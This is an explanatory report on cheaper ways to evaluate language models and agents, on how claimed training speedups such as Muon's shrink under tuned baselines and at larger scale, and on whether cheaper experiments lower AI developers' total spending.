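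A fixed short test can't suit both a weak model and a strong one. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) choose each question based on the model's earlier answers, as some computerized school exams do. The next question is usually harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one. They estimated the questions' properties from the results of 102 models and tested the method on six others, each at 61 to 94 points during its training.

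The table compares their method with accuracy on randomly chosen questions. Results are averaged over six benchmarks. The rank error is how far a model's rank on one benchmark is from its rank on another that tests the same skill. The variation is how much the score jumps between successive points in training. Lower is better for both.

| Questions per benchmark | Rank error, random | Rank error, adaptive | Variation, random | Variation, adaptive |
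|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

Ten adaptively chosen questions did nearly as well as 500 random ones. The method also avoids questions with wrong answer keys, because these do little to separate strong models from weak ones. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 such questions on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set. By contrast, scores on the fixed 100-question tests from Maia Polo and colleagues varied more during training than accuracy on 100 random questions did (30.5 compared with 19.8).

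A simpler method than item response theory may be enough to predict a full score. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) choose questions that track the overall score but don't duplicate one another, then predict the full score with a penalized regression. With results from 30 earlier models and 5% of the questions, their method had smaller errors than older methods, including that of Maia Polo and colleagues. It did poorly when very few earlier models were available.

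The same idea works for whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using scores for only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Developers can thus compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, without new runs. However, a single ability score hides specialization. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

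### Signal and noise in a benchmark

A benchmark can have thousands of questions and still be a poor guide for choosing between methods. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Allen Institute for AI, compares a benchmark's signal with its noise. The signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar compute. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. If the models' scores range from 30% to 36% and the standard deviation over the last checkpoints is 0.5 points, the signal-to-noise ratio is 6 / 0.5 = 12.

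Checkpoints require no extra training. To test whether they can substitute for repeated runs, the team trained 20 models with a billion parameters, varying the starting parameters in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across a run's final checkpoints also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting parameters and 0.86 for data order. Researchers with only one run can therefore use its final checkpoints to identify which benchmarks give less reliable scores.

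The ratio of signal to noise also explained 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how reliably small models picked the better dataset for a billion-parameter model, in experiments with the DataDecide models. Heineman and colleagues tried three ways of raising it:

- Dropping noisy subjects. The 16 MMLU subjects with the best ratios, out of 57, picked the better dataset 2.6 percentage points more often than the full test.
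- Averaging the last few checkpoints. This raised the share of correct choices on the average of 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%.
- Measuring the loss on the right answer instead of accuracy. On a test of short Python programs, the ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8, and correct choices from 68% to 95%.

The last gain comes partly from changing the target, because the small models predict which dataset gives the larger model a lower loss on the right answers. A developer who cares about accuracy still has to check that lower loss comes with higher accuracy, and in the DataDecide experiments it often didn't for mathematics. The evidence that noisy subjects contain more faulty questions is weak. Ten of the 20 subjects with the most errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, but about seven would be expected there by chance.

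### What it costs to evaluate an agent

Evaluation becomes expensive with agents, models that work through many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison, cost about $40,000 for nine benchmarks, with one run for each combination of model and scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives the costs for seven of these benchmarks.

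| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Median cost of a run | Highest cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | Using websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SWE-bench Verified (part) | Fixing software | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| CoreBench Hard | Reproducing research | 45 | $66 | $510 |
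| USACO | Programming contests | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | $22 | $180 |

Testing one agent on all seven costs a median of about $800. A frontier developer with a research budget in the billions could afford to do this a thousand times, for about $800,000, but a university team could not. SWE-bench Verified costs a median of $3.26 per task, so running one agent on the 6,300 tasks in the paired example would cost about $20,000, if that many tasks existed.

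To reduce these costs, Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. Tasks that every agent solves or every agent fails can't help rank the agents. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Agent rankings on the remaining tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with those on the full benchmark, compared with 0.82 for random tasks and 0.64 for the hardest ones. The filter doesn't suit SciCode, which has only four tasks of medium difficulty.

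Predicted rankings remained more accurate than predicted scores when the agents used a scaffold that was absent from the earlier results. The best selection methods still ranked about 90% of pairs correctly, but the R² for predicted scores fell to 0.65. A short test may therefore identify the better of two agents without accurately estimating their scores.

More recent figures are similar. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) selects 20% of the tasks before running any of them. On SWE-bench Verified, this lowers the cost of testing GPT 5.2 Codex from $225 to $47. *EarlyEval* (2026) saves steps within each task by stopping the agent once a classifier can confidently predict success or failure.

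Whether the $178 is worth saving depends on how close the agents are. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. If two agents differ on 8% of them, or 40 tasks, one agent has to win at least 27 of the 40 for the result to be significant at the 5% level. In a random fifth of the benchmark, or 100 tasks, they differ on about eight, and one agent has to win all eight. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that the usual formulas understate the uncertainty on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

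### How short tests fail

Short tests rely on new models succeeding and failing in the same pattern as old ones. A change in architecture or training data can break that pattern. Maia Polo and colleagues tested 40 models specialized in fields such as code, biology and finance. Score estimates became clearly less accurate when the questions were chosen by earlier models' right and wrong answers, but lost little accuracy when they were chosen with item response theory.

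Models that are better than all their predecessors cause a different problem. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no earlier model answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty rating, so an adaptive test can't separate the harder ones from the easier ones. Agents improve quickly enough for this to matter within months. Ndzomga found that the selected tasks became less suitable over three and a half months, and recommends occasionally running the full benchmark to check the rankings.

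Even when the rank correlation is high, the best models can also be ranked in the wrong order. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so ranking 90% of pairs correctly leaves 19 in the wrong order. Most of these are likely to be neighbors with similar scores, the kind of pair a developer compares when choosing between its two best versions. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) makes the related point that the same fraction of tasks can be enough for one comparison but not another.

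A developer can limit this risk by using short tests only to eliminate weak candidates, and the full benchmark to choose among the rest. Testing 20 versions on 5% of a benchmark and then the best three on all of it takes as much compute as four full evaluations, instead of 20.

Leaked questions can inflate the score on a short test more than on a long one. Training text from the web may include published benchmarks and their answers. Suppose a model that would otherwise score 80% has memorized the answers to 50 MMLU questions, ten of which it would have missed. Its score on all 14,000 questions rises by 0.07 points. If all 50 are in a published 100-question version, its score on that version rises by ten points. Comparing that score with the score on a random sample of the remaining questions would expose such a leak, but detecting a leak of the whole benchmark requires new questions.

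## Checking whether a claimed saving is real

Papers on training methods often report a speedup, such as "trains twice as fast". The figure applies to one model size, one baseline and one way of counting costs, and it can shrink when any of these changes. Compute-equivalent gain is therefore best treated as a function of scale, f(C). If the old method reaches a certain loss with C FLOP, the new method reaches it with

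C/f(C)

We define f(C) as the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match the old method's run of C FLOP. If f(10²⁰) is 2, the new method matches a run of 10²⁰ FLOP with 5 × 10¹⁹. A method is scale-independent if f is the same at every C, and scale-dependent if it isn't. A twofold speedup reported in a paper is the value of f at the scale tested, but a developer planning a run a thousand times larger needs the value at that larger scale.

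### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and others compared hundreds of language models and estimated that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They began with ablations, experiments in which they undid one improvement in a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss.

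| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the inputs of each layer instead of the outputs | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of simple gradient descent | 1.67 |
| A newer way of encoding word positions (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GELU) | 1.17 |
| A different learning-rate schedule | less than 1.05 |

The team also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before 2017, which reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 7.9. For four changes made since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55 and the measured gain 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't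 suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The size of the discrepancy depends on the measurement, since the measured figures come from curves fitted to models of many sizes, and individual training runs gave 5.9 instead of 7.9 and 2.7 instead of 1.33.

Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts models (2x), better data (3x) and better tokenizers (1.6x) raises the total to about 76x. That still leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

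Most of the rest, according to the study, comes from scale. The team trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the loss above the minimum possible fell as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for modern transformers. The gain therefore grows as the transformer's compute to the power

0.093/0.067 − 1 ≈ 0.39

so ten times the compute makes the gain about 2.4 times as large. At a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a loss of 4.4, it needed 29 times as much.

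Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers gives a gain of 352 at that scale, the move from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's another 3.7, and all the other changes together 2.6. The total is about 3,360. The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale:

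log(352 × 3.7)/log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

Logarithms suit gains that multiply, because a tenfold gain then counts the same whether it comes first or last.

### What follows for small laboratories and cheap tests

If this is right, better algorithms have helped large developers much more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the study estimates a total gain of about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

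However, 10¹⁶ FLOP costs only about two cents at the prices in the Chinchilla example. A university team can easily afford runs of 10²⁰ FLOP, which cost about $220 each. At that scale, the study's fitted curves imply that an early transformer of well-chosen size is nearly 300 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with about 1,300 times at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. A team testing at 10²⁰ FLOP would therefore miss part of the benefit, but far less than one testing at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

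Scale dependence is a bigger problem for anyone who screens ideas with small runs. Suppose a new method matches the old one at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a gain of 1, and its gain grows by half with every tenfold increase in compute. At Chinchilla's compute the gain would be about 10, but a researcher who tested the method only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would reject it. The opposite error also happens. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

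A better screening test is to run each method at several scales and check whether the gain grows or shrinks as scale increases. One run each at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP costs about $250 per method. The result still depends on the baseline. In Gundlach and colleagues' model, the efficiency of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, entirely because budgets grow, but does not improve relative to ordinary transformers of the same scale.

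### How far to trust the study

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million. Epoch AI points out that the conclusions rest on extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the exponents matter a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of it on a logarithmic scale. In the ICML version, they had put the total at 6,930, twice the current figure.

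The LSTM may also be a weak baseline. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's gain at a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. That supports the direction of the result but suggests a smaller effect.

The study may underestimate two other sources of progress. It included no experiments on data, but Epoch AI thinks better data, including text generated by stronger models, may explain much of the improvement. It also assumes a constant gain of 2 from mixture-of-experts models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which this gain grows with compute, reaching 7 at 10²² FLOP in one and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. A gain of 7 would raise the total from 3,360 to almost 12,000.

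The 22,000-fold figure is uncertain. *Note on selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains that such estimates are too low if the developers with the best methods in a given year also used the most compute, and too high if they used the least.

The most valuable methods may instead favor large scale because developers were scaling up throughout this period. They looked for methods that would help in large runs and had little reason to improve tiny models. If so, progress at small scale may have been slow only because few people worked on it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation, reporting that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach the loss of GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs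 contributed nothing to this gain. Developers limited to a fixed amount of compute might therefore make faster progress than the MIT study implies.

### What tuning the baseline does to a speedup

Controlled tests of optimizers show how much of a claimed speedup can come from a weak baseline. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. AdamW, the standard choice, sets the step size for each parameter separately. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each layer's table of parameters as a whole. An ordinary update changes the layer's behavior strongly in a few directions and weakly in the rest. Muon rescales the update so that all directions change by about the same amount.

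In 2025, researchers at Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, reported that Muon needs about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss. The paper *Muon* (2025), which studies mixture-of-experts and other designs, reports a similar figure of 48% to 52%. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 trained their models with Muon.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) list ten optimizers with claimed speedups of 1.4 to 3 times over AdamW. They suspected that the papers reporting these speedups had tuned AdamW poorly. Many had copied its settings from GPT-3. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, which is as large a speedup as was claimed for most of the new optimizers.

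The team then compared AdamW with ten alternatives on equal terms. For each optimizer, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. To measure each alternative's speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's results and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters the best was about 1.1 times as fast.

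An earlier correction concerned LAMB, an optimizer that supposedly beat Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, when batches were very large. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) tuned Adam properly and got a loss of 1.277 on the same task, compared with 1.342 for LAMB.

Researchers disagree about whether the gain shrinks as models grow. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found smaller speedups for larger models. But Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, attribute the decline to poor settings for the new optimizers. When they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay correctly for model size, Muon and two related optimizers kept a gain of about 1.4 up to 1.4 billion parameters. Without the adjustment, the gain quickly disappeared as models grew. Wen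 and colleagues had predicted the settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW.

A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), again measured a gain of about 1.1 for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. MuonH, a variant that fixes the overall size of the parameter tables instead of using weight decay, reached 1.2 to 1.3, and its lead grew with longer training.

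| Source | Parameters | Gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's claim | 0.4 to 1.5 billion | 2 |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.1 billion | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.3 to 0.5 billion | about 1.3 |
| Wen and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.2 to 1.4 billion | about 1.4 |
| *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* | 1.2 billion | 1.1 (MuonH: 1.2 to 1.3) |

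In the Chinchilla example, a gain of 2 would save $660,000, a gain of 1.4 $380,000, and a gain of 1.1 $120,000.

Much larger tests also favor Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) compares it with AdamW on mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens, and 72 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion. Muon reached a lower loss, and its main advantage was that it still worked well with batches two or three times as large. Larger batches let more chips work in parallel, which shortens a run but doesn't by itself reduce the FLOP. The team also set the learning rates so that the optimizers' updates had the same typical size, rather than tuning each optimizer separately.

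### Counting the new method's own overhead

These speedups mostly count tokens, and the 6ND rule leaves out the arithmetic of the optimizer. For AdamW this hardly matters, but Muon has to multiply whole tables of parameters together. For a table of n by n parameters, each round of Muon's calculation takes three multiplications of 2n³ FLOP, and the usual five rounds take 30n³. Training the same table on a batch of B tokens takes 6n²B. The overhead is therefore

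30n³/(6n²B) = 5n/B

The overhead is about 8% with tables 8,192 wide and batches of half a million tokens, and 47% with tables 384 wide and batches of 4,096 tokens. In mixture-of-experts models each expert processes only part of the batch, so the overhead for its tables is higher than a calculation from the full batch size would give.

Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, measured the effect on two small language models, the larger of which had those 384-wide tables. With equal data, Muon's loss on new text was 5% and 7% lower than AdamW's. But Muon's updates took 56% to 63% of the training time, compared with about 9% for AdamW. When both optimizers ran for the same time, AdamW's loss was 3.6% lower than Muon's on the smaller model and about the same on the larger.

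Running time can depart from what the FLOP count implies by more than the formula suggests. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022) found that operations with the same FLOP count can differ tenfold in running time, mainly because some spend longer moving data. In one test, splitting an image network's layers into smaller pieces reduced the FLOP count but made the network slower. A developer who pays by the hour should therefore measure time as well.

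### Five checks on one claim

A reader can test a claimed saving with the checks below, in order. The example is Moonshot's claim that Muon halves training compute.

1. Tuned baseline. According to Wen and colleagues, Moonshot's comparison used the same learning rate and weight decay for both optimizers. The best values usually differ, so this can favor either one. With careful tuning, the gain falls from 2 to between 1.1 and 1.4. The new method needs tuning too. When Akhtar and colleagues picked one of 23 candidate settings at random, the average loss during training was 14% above the best for Muon and 8% for AdamW.

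2. Equal total compute, including overhead. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that a good implementation keeps the overhead of optimizers like Muon below 10%. That is small compared with a gain of 2, but it could cancel a gain of 1.1 almost entirely. The total should also include any extra runs needed to tune the new method.

3. Several seeds. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. A gain of 1.1 then corresponds to about 0.5% of the loss, or 0.015 at a loss of 3. Two runs of the same method with different seeds can differ by that much, so one pair of runs can't establish the gain. Akhtar and colleagues used five seeds for each of two language and two image tasks. With equal data, Muon won all 20 pairs, so its advantage per token is real, at least in small models.

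4. At least three scales. Two sizes can show that a gain is shrinking but not whether it will level off. Moonshot tested several sizes but only one ratio of tokens to parameters. With eight or more times as many tokens, Wen and colleagues found that the related optimizer Soap overtook Muon on some models. Their fitted curves also predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. The Nvidia results at 30 billion and 72 billion make a general reversal unlikely, although the models and batch sizes were very different.

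5. Results on the intended use. A lower loss doesn't guarantee a better product. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues' longest-trained models averaged 67.0% on ten benchmarks with Muon and 67.2% with AdamW. In Nvidia's 72-billion-parameter test, the Muon model scored 4.5 points higher on coding but 3.3 points lower on mathematics. Most developers also train the model further for particular tasks, which is called fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, compared the two optimizers in nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. Muon always had the lower loss before fine-tuning. Given enough pretraining data, though, the AdamW models learned the new task better while forgetting less of what they already knew. On a set of mathematics questions, this reversal came at 320 tokens per parameter for models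 with 30 million parameters, but at only 10 for models with 600 million, half of Chinchilla's ratio. A developer who plans to fine-tune should therefore compare the fine-tuned models before switching to Muon.

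## Whether cheaper research lowers total spending

Even a verified saving may not reduce a developer's total spending. A compute-equivalent gain of 2 halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, but the developer can respond by running more experiments or training a larger model.

In 1865, after more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal, the economist William Stanley Jevons wrote that it is "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think that using fuel economically means using less of it. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes the passage. Economists use the term "rebound effect" for the extra use that a saving causes.

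### How strong the rebound must be

The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε. If a 1% fall in the cost of an experiment raises the number of experiments by ε%, then

number of experiments ∝ cost^(−ε)

total spending = cost × number ∝ cost^(1 − ε)

If the cost of an experiment halves and the elasticity is 0.5, the developer runs 1.4 times as many experiments and spends 29% less. With an elasticity of 1, it runs twice as many and spends the same. With 1.5, it runs 2.8 times as many and spends 41% more.

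Past rebounds in energy use have been fairly weak. *Carbon Connect* (2024), a paper on sustainable computing, cites estimates of 10% to 40% of the expected saving. With a 40% rebound, halving the cost reduces spending by 30% instead of 50%, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.5.

Demand for AI computing may respond more strongly. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that this demand has no natural limit as long as more compute gives better results. This is a prediction, mainly about running models rather than developing them. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which applies Jevons's reasoning to automated evaluation, warns against treating the rebound as a law, partly because other costs remain when one falls. If an experiment takes $1,000 of compute and $1,000 of staff time, cutting the compute cost to $100 lowers the total by only 45%.

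The price elasticity of demand for AI experiments is unknown. Estimating it would require data on developers' total research spending over time and the makeup of their experimental compute, and Cunningham and colleagues list both among the gaps in public data.

### A model of labor and compute

Because research needs people as well as chips, a saving on experiments can change how a developer divides its money between them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets out a simple model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

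speed of algorithmic progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labor depends on how fast people work as well as how many there are, so AI assistance increases it. If every experiment needed a tenth of the compute, the effect would be the same as having ten times the research compute, which multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by 10^0.45, or about 2.8. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds 0.3 or 0.7 for compute somewhat plausible, which would change the multiplier to 2.0 or 5.0. He attributes two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. If training runs kept growing at the old rate, overall progress would be about 2.2 times as fast.

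Real statistical methods reduce the compute needed for only some experiments. If pilot runs take 10% of research compute and come to need only a tenth as much, the same total compute budget supports 1.1 times as much research, and algorithmic progress speeds up by about 4%.

The model also shows how to divide a fixed budget. A 1% increase in labor speeds up progress by 0.55%, and a 1% increase in compute speeds it up by 0.45%. The division is best when an extra dollar adds the same amount of progress in either use:

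0.55 ÷ spending on labor = 0.45 ÷ spending on compute

Compute therefore gets 45% of the budget. The price of an experiment doesn't appear in the equation, so if experiments become ten times cheaper, the developer still spends the same amount on compute and runs ten times as many experiments.

Total spending depends on what the developer wants. The table shows three ways a developer that had been spending $55 million on labor and $45 million on compute could respond to a tenfold saving.

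| Response to the saving | Labor | Compute | Total | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same staff and experiments | $55 million | $4.5 million | $59.5 million | 1 |
| Keep the same progress at the lowest cost | $19.5 million | $16 million | $35.5 million | 1 |
| Keep the same budget | $55 million | $45 million | $100 million | 2.8 |

A developer could also raise its budget, since a given amount of progress now costs about a third as much. Its total spending rises if its demand for progress has a price elasticity above 1. That elasticity depends on how much the developer gains from better models, and it can't be determined from the economic model used here.

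### If people and chips can't replace each other

Greenblatt's formula assumes that labor can partly make up for a lack of compute, and the reverse. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a more general formula:

research effort = (γ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × labor^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The constant γ sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labor and compute replace each other. When σ approaches 1, the formula takes the same form as Greenblatt's. When σ approaches 0, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycles and riders. When σ is above 1, they replace each other easily, for example because researchers can run fewer experiments if they choose them more carefully.

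The next table applies the formula to the same $100 million budget after a tenfold saving on experiments. It assumes that 45% of the budget went to compute before the saving and that research effort determines the speed of progress.

| Elasticity of substitution | New spending on compute | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $7.6 million | 1.7 |
| 1 | $45 million | 2.8 |
| 2.58 | $97 million | 6.2 |

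With an elasticity of 0, extra experiments are useless without more people to run them, so the developer moves most of the compute money to staff. If it can't hire, the saving doesn't speed up research, but the compute bill still drops by $40.5 million.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how the ratio of research compute to staff changed with the relative prices of the two at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They obtained 2.58, which means labor and compute replace each other easily. But useful experiments may need to be larger when frontier models are larger. Adjusting for the size of training runs gave −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

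The estimates use 27 observations, one for each company and year, and a rough measure of research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes research compute move with the size of training runs, which may account for much of the second result. Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive.

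The adjusted version does clarify what better pilot runs could achieve. It counts the number of near-frontier experiments a developer can afford:

experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here x measures how well small runs substitute for large ones. If a run a thousandth of the full size gives the same information, x is 1,000. Better statistics raise x, but as frontier models grow, experiments need more compute, which offsets the gain. If training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, then about a year and a half after a tenfold improvement in x, each experiment takes as much compute as it did before the improvement.

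### How much research compute sped up Anthropic

In November 2026, researchers used Greenblatt's model to argue about how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. The dispute began with *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

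Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. If AI makes researchers k times as productive, the company has a strong incentive to expand research compute by the same factor, because the researchers now have more ideas to test. Progress then speeds up by

k^0.55 × k^0.45 = k

On a logarithmic scale, faster labor accounts for 55% of this and extra compute for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI and 36% for added research compute, with 20% for other causes. If the speed of progress doubled, AI would have multiplied it by 1.36, added research compute by 1.28 and other causes by 1.15.

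Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives instead of measuring it, and assumes that each additional chip-hour costs the same as the last. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli concedes that this assumption is probably false, but calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling. Some increase is likely, because Anthropic's short-term contracts cost significantly more than its long-term ones in the third quarter of 2026.

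Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes the opposite, that the growth of labor accelerated but the growth of compute didn't. In that case, labor alone roughly doubled the pace, which would rule out the strongest claims that research can't speed up without more compute. Davidson still thinks a shortage of compute could slow progress later.

The speedup required of researchers depends on whether research compute expands with their labor. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats labor and experiment compute as equally important. She estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithmic progress to be two to three times as fast. If compute grows only at its old rate, labor must speed up by the square of that factor, which is four to nine times. If research compute expands in step with labor, a speedup of two to three times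 is enough. Anthropic staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times, which is closer to the higher range, but such self-reports are weak evidence.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the dispute, because a company can shift chips to experiments from training or from serving customers. Monthly figures for Anthropic's research compute would largely settle it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. If Tadepalli is right, developers spend more on compute when AI makes ideas and code cheaper.

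### Spending rose while methods improved

Past growth in spending looks like a strong rebound. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 10 a year. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute grew about fourfold a year over roughly the same period. If the savings alone had caused that growth, the elasticity would be between 1.6 and 2.3.

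But spending also rose for other reasons. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by the following May, and some of the new compute served its customers. Lenders also financed expansion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's computing systems and data centers, and investors arranged much of it before revenue surged. Without better methods, developers might have spent even more on larger training runs, since those would have been their only way to improve their models.

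Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute, which leads to better models. More efficient methods strengthen that loop, but estimating by how much would require comparing developers that adopted such methods with similar ones that didn't.

Meta is a clearer case of rebound. According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, Meta found that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite significant efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses. This finding covers all of Meta's AI work, so it may not hold for research alone.

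The best-known case is that of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million H800-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released a reasoning model built on V3, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day as investors worried that developers would need fewer chips. Investment grew instead, and within two weeks Alphabet and Amazon announced capital spending plans for 2025 of about $75 billion and $100 billion, each more than the company had spent in 2024.

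This sequence doesn't show that cheaper training caused the investment. Companies plan data centers well ahead, and OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center project, before Nvidia's shares fell. DeepSeek also stated that its figure left out earlier research and experiments, which usually account for most research compute. The episode is better evidence against the investors' fear, because demand for chips didn't collapse after a widely publicized saving.

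### Who gains from savings

A university with a fixed budget spends everything it saves on more research. If its experiments cost a tenth as much, it can run ten times as many, and in Greenblatt's model its work then advances 2.8 times as fast. There is fairly good evidence that it could run the extra experiments, since researchers tested many of the methods on models that a university can afford to train, but the 2.8 figure is only as reliable as the exponents in Greenblatt's model.

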